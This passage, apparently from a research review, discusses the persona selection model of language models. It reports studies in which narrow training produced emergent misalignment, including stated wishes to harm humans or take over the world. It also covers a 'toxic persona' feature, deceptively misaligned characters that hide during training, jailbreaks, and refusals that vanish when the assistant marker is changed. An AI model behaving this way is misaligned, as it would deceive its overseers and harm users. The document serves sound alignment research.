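Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from models' internal activations. Sparse autoencoders break these activations down into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. An autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works after post-training, which suggests that the features keep much the same meaning. Marks and colleagues also cite the Assistant Axis, which already exists in pretrained models. They warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much post-training reuses existing features.

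Marks and colleagues are less committed to a fixed set of personas than the word "selection" suggests. They don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona or that a model always stays in character, and they leave open how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain. They discuss the possibility of a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. For example, training a model to keep users engaged could produce a router that changes the persona whenever the user seems bored. Post-training would then have created the switching, and how often it happened would depend on the user's messages. Another possibility is that the model simulates a whole story in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The character would change while the story stayed fixed, which is compatible with the weak claim but not the strong one.

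### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that training acts on whole characters. As Marks and colleagues report, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. In related work, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

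According to the persona selection model, insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and such a character also behaves badly elsewhere. This explains why the wider bad behavior disappears when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The replies are almost the same, but they are now evidence of obedience.

Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that combined examples with system prompts, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found features that became more active in the misaligned versions. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened one of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, and decreased when they weakened it. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the later training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned.

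Training changed the model's parameters in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a persona can change within a conversation. They also don't show whether a malicious persona gained weight in the mixture or the Assistant itself became more malicious. Sampling several replies from each conversation could help distinguish these two explanations. Suppose a fifth of all replies are misaligned. If a fixed persona that always misbehaves has a weight of 20 per cent, two replies in the same conversation will both be misaligned 20 per cent of the time. If the Assistant instead has an independent 20 per cent chance of misbehaving at each reply, both will be misaligned only 4 per cent of the time.

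Training can change what a named persona does. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. The training gave a character new behaviour, rather than only changing the weights of existing characters in a mixture.

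Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of neural network activity that control character traits. In the underlying research, Chen and colleagues found that training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all strengthen or weaken the same patterns. Training and conversation therefore seem to act on the same representation, as we would expect if both provide evidence about the speaker.

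In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied how these patterns develop by examining four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during pretraining. For each trait, they derived a steering vector from in-character and out-of-character text, much as Bigelow and colleagues did for their personas. They then applied the vector while the model answered each of 20 neutral questions ten times.

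The method worked after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early versions steered the finished assistant towards the traits, so post-training had not erased the directions. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which the model imitates example replies, weakened steering only towards impoliteness. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective after the next stage, which trains on preferences between replies. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference.

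A smaller prior weight could explain the weaker steering. If a vector adds 4 nats to a persona's log-odds, a persona that starts at log-odds of −3 rises from 5 to 73 per cent probability, while one that starts at −6 rises only from 0.2 to 12 per cent. But a milder persona would also respond less to steering. The experiment shows that a direction survived post-training, but not that an ill-behaved component did. Researchers added the vector by hand, and it may be that no text would have the same effect.

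### An underspecified assistant

A model can only select a persona if the training data describe one in enough detail. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that when developers first asked language models to continue the words of a helpful AI, the training text contained no such character. *Jan's Shortform* summarises the essay as saying that instructions and training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness constrained the character only lightly. People's writing about AI assistants then entered the training data of later models and filled in more of the character. Ko and Geiping link this underspecified character to persona drift, since a model has to fill the gaps with patterns from disparate sources.

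This is compatible with the persona selection model, but it changes what a small α would mean. If training determines the assistant's behavior only in situations like those it covers, many possible characters would behave the same way in those situations but differently in others. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay made this point about misalignment, arguing that many characters, some of them deceptively misaligned, would produce no misaligned text during training, and that descriptions of AI in the training data could influence which of them the model adopts. Another commenter, evhub, agreed with most of the essay but disagreed that discussing possible alignment problems substantially affects models.

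Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that effect in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its content about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, and adding documents about aligned AI reduced it. *Alignment Pretraining* calls these tendencies "alignment priors" and reports that they persist through post-training. The name suggests a change in α, but documents about misaligned AI could also teach a model how an AI persona behaves.

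### A persona written into pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach, adding text in the intended assistant's voice to the pretraining data. A language model wrote first-person reflections on about 10 per cent of the documents, split equally by token count between harmful and benign ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and assessed the documents against a written constitution. Each reflection followed the same marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a conversation.

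The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some received the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, some at both times and some not at all. Minder and colleagues then trained all of them on the same 300,000 single-turn conversations, whose replies followed the style of the reflections.

In moral dilemmas with two options, one of them risky, models that had received reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than models that had received them only at the end, and 18 points less often than models that had received none. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the differences were only about 4 and 2 points. All versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than those without, but adding reflections only at the end of pretraining worked at least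 as well as including them throughout.

The comparison between early and late reflections is evidence against the strict conditioning view. Both versions learned from exactly the same tokens, so if training only added up evidence about fixed hypotheses, they should have ended with the same weights on those hypotheses. They differed considerably on the dilemmas. The late reflections arrived while the training step size was being reduced, which may explain part of the difference, but Bayes' rule has no step size, so this explanation is also inconsistent with strict conditioning.

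An installed persona still has to become the Assistant, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies resembled the reflections. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited one article of the constitution. Models without reflections never cited the missing article, but models with early reflections still cited it at an average of 21 per cent of their usual rate, and they could have learned about it only in pretraining.

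The conditions for binding are not yet clear. In preliminary results at the smaller scale, Minder, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that reflections reduced successful attacks by about 60 per cent when post-training used the same marker for the assistant, but not at all when it used a different one. In the later experiments, matching the marker had only a small effect.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training determines which persona the assistant becomes but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. That goes beyond their evidence, since they used only supervised fine-tuning on single-turn conversations. They mention reinforcement learning as an open problem. Their tests also used separate questions, so they don't show how quickly one persona replaces another in a conversation or whether the first returns.

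One test does raise doubts about treating a persona as a unit. When Minder and colleagues changed the assistant marker after training, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, but their choices in the dilemmas hardly changed. If the marker had shifted weight from one complete persona to another, refusals and values should have changed together. The dilemmas did use a different measure, the probabilities of two fixed options, while refusals were measured in generated text. Still, to explain this result, a mixture would need separate components for an assistant that refuses and one that has the same values but complies.

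Further training also changed behaviour it did not target. After 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model. Choices in the dilemmas also became worse, though models with early reflections still did better than the others. Including 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the success rate at about 2 per cent. The chemistry text neither rewarded harmful replies nor penalised refusals, so a behaviour can fade without any training against it. A waluigi that never appears in training could fade in the same way, even though it is never penalised.
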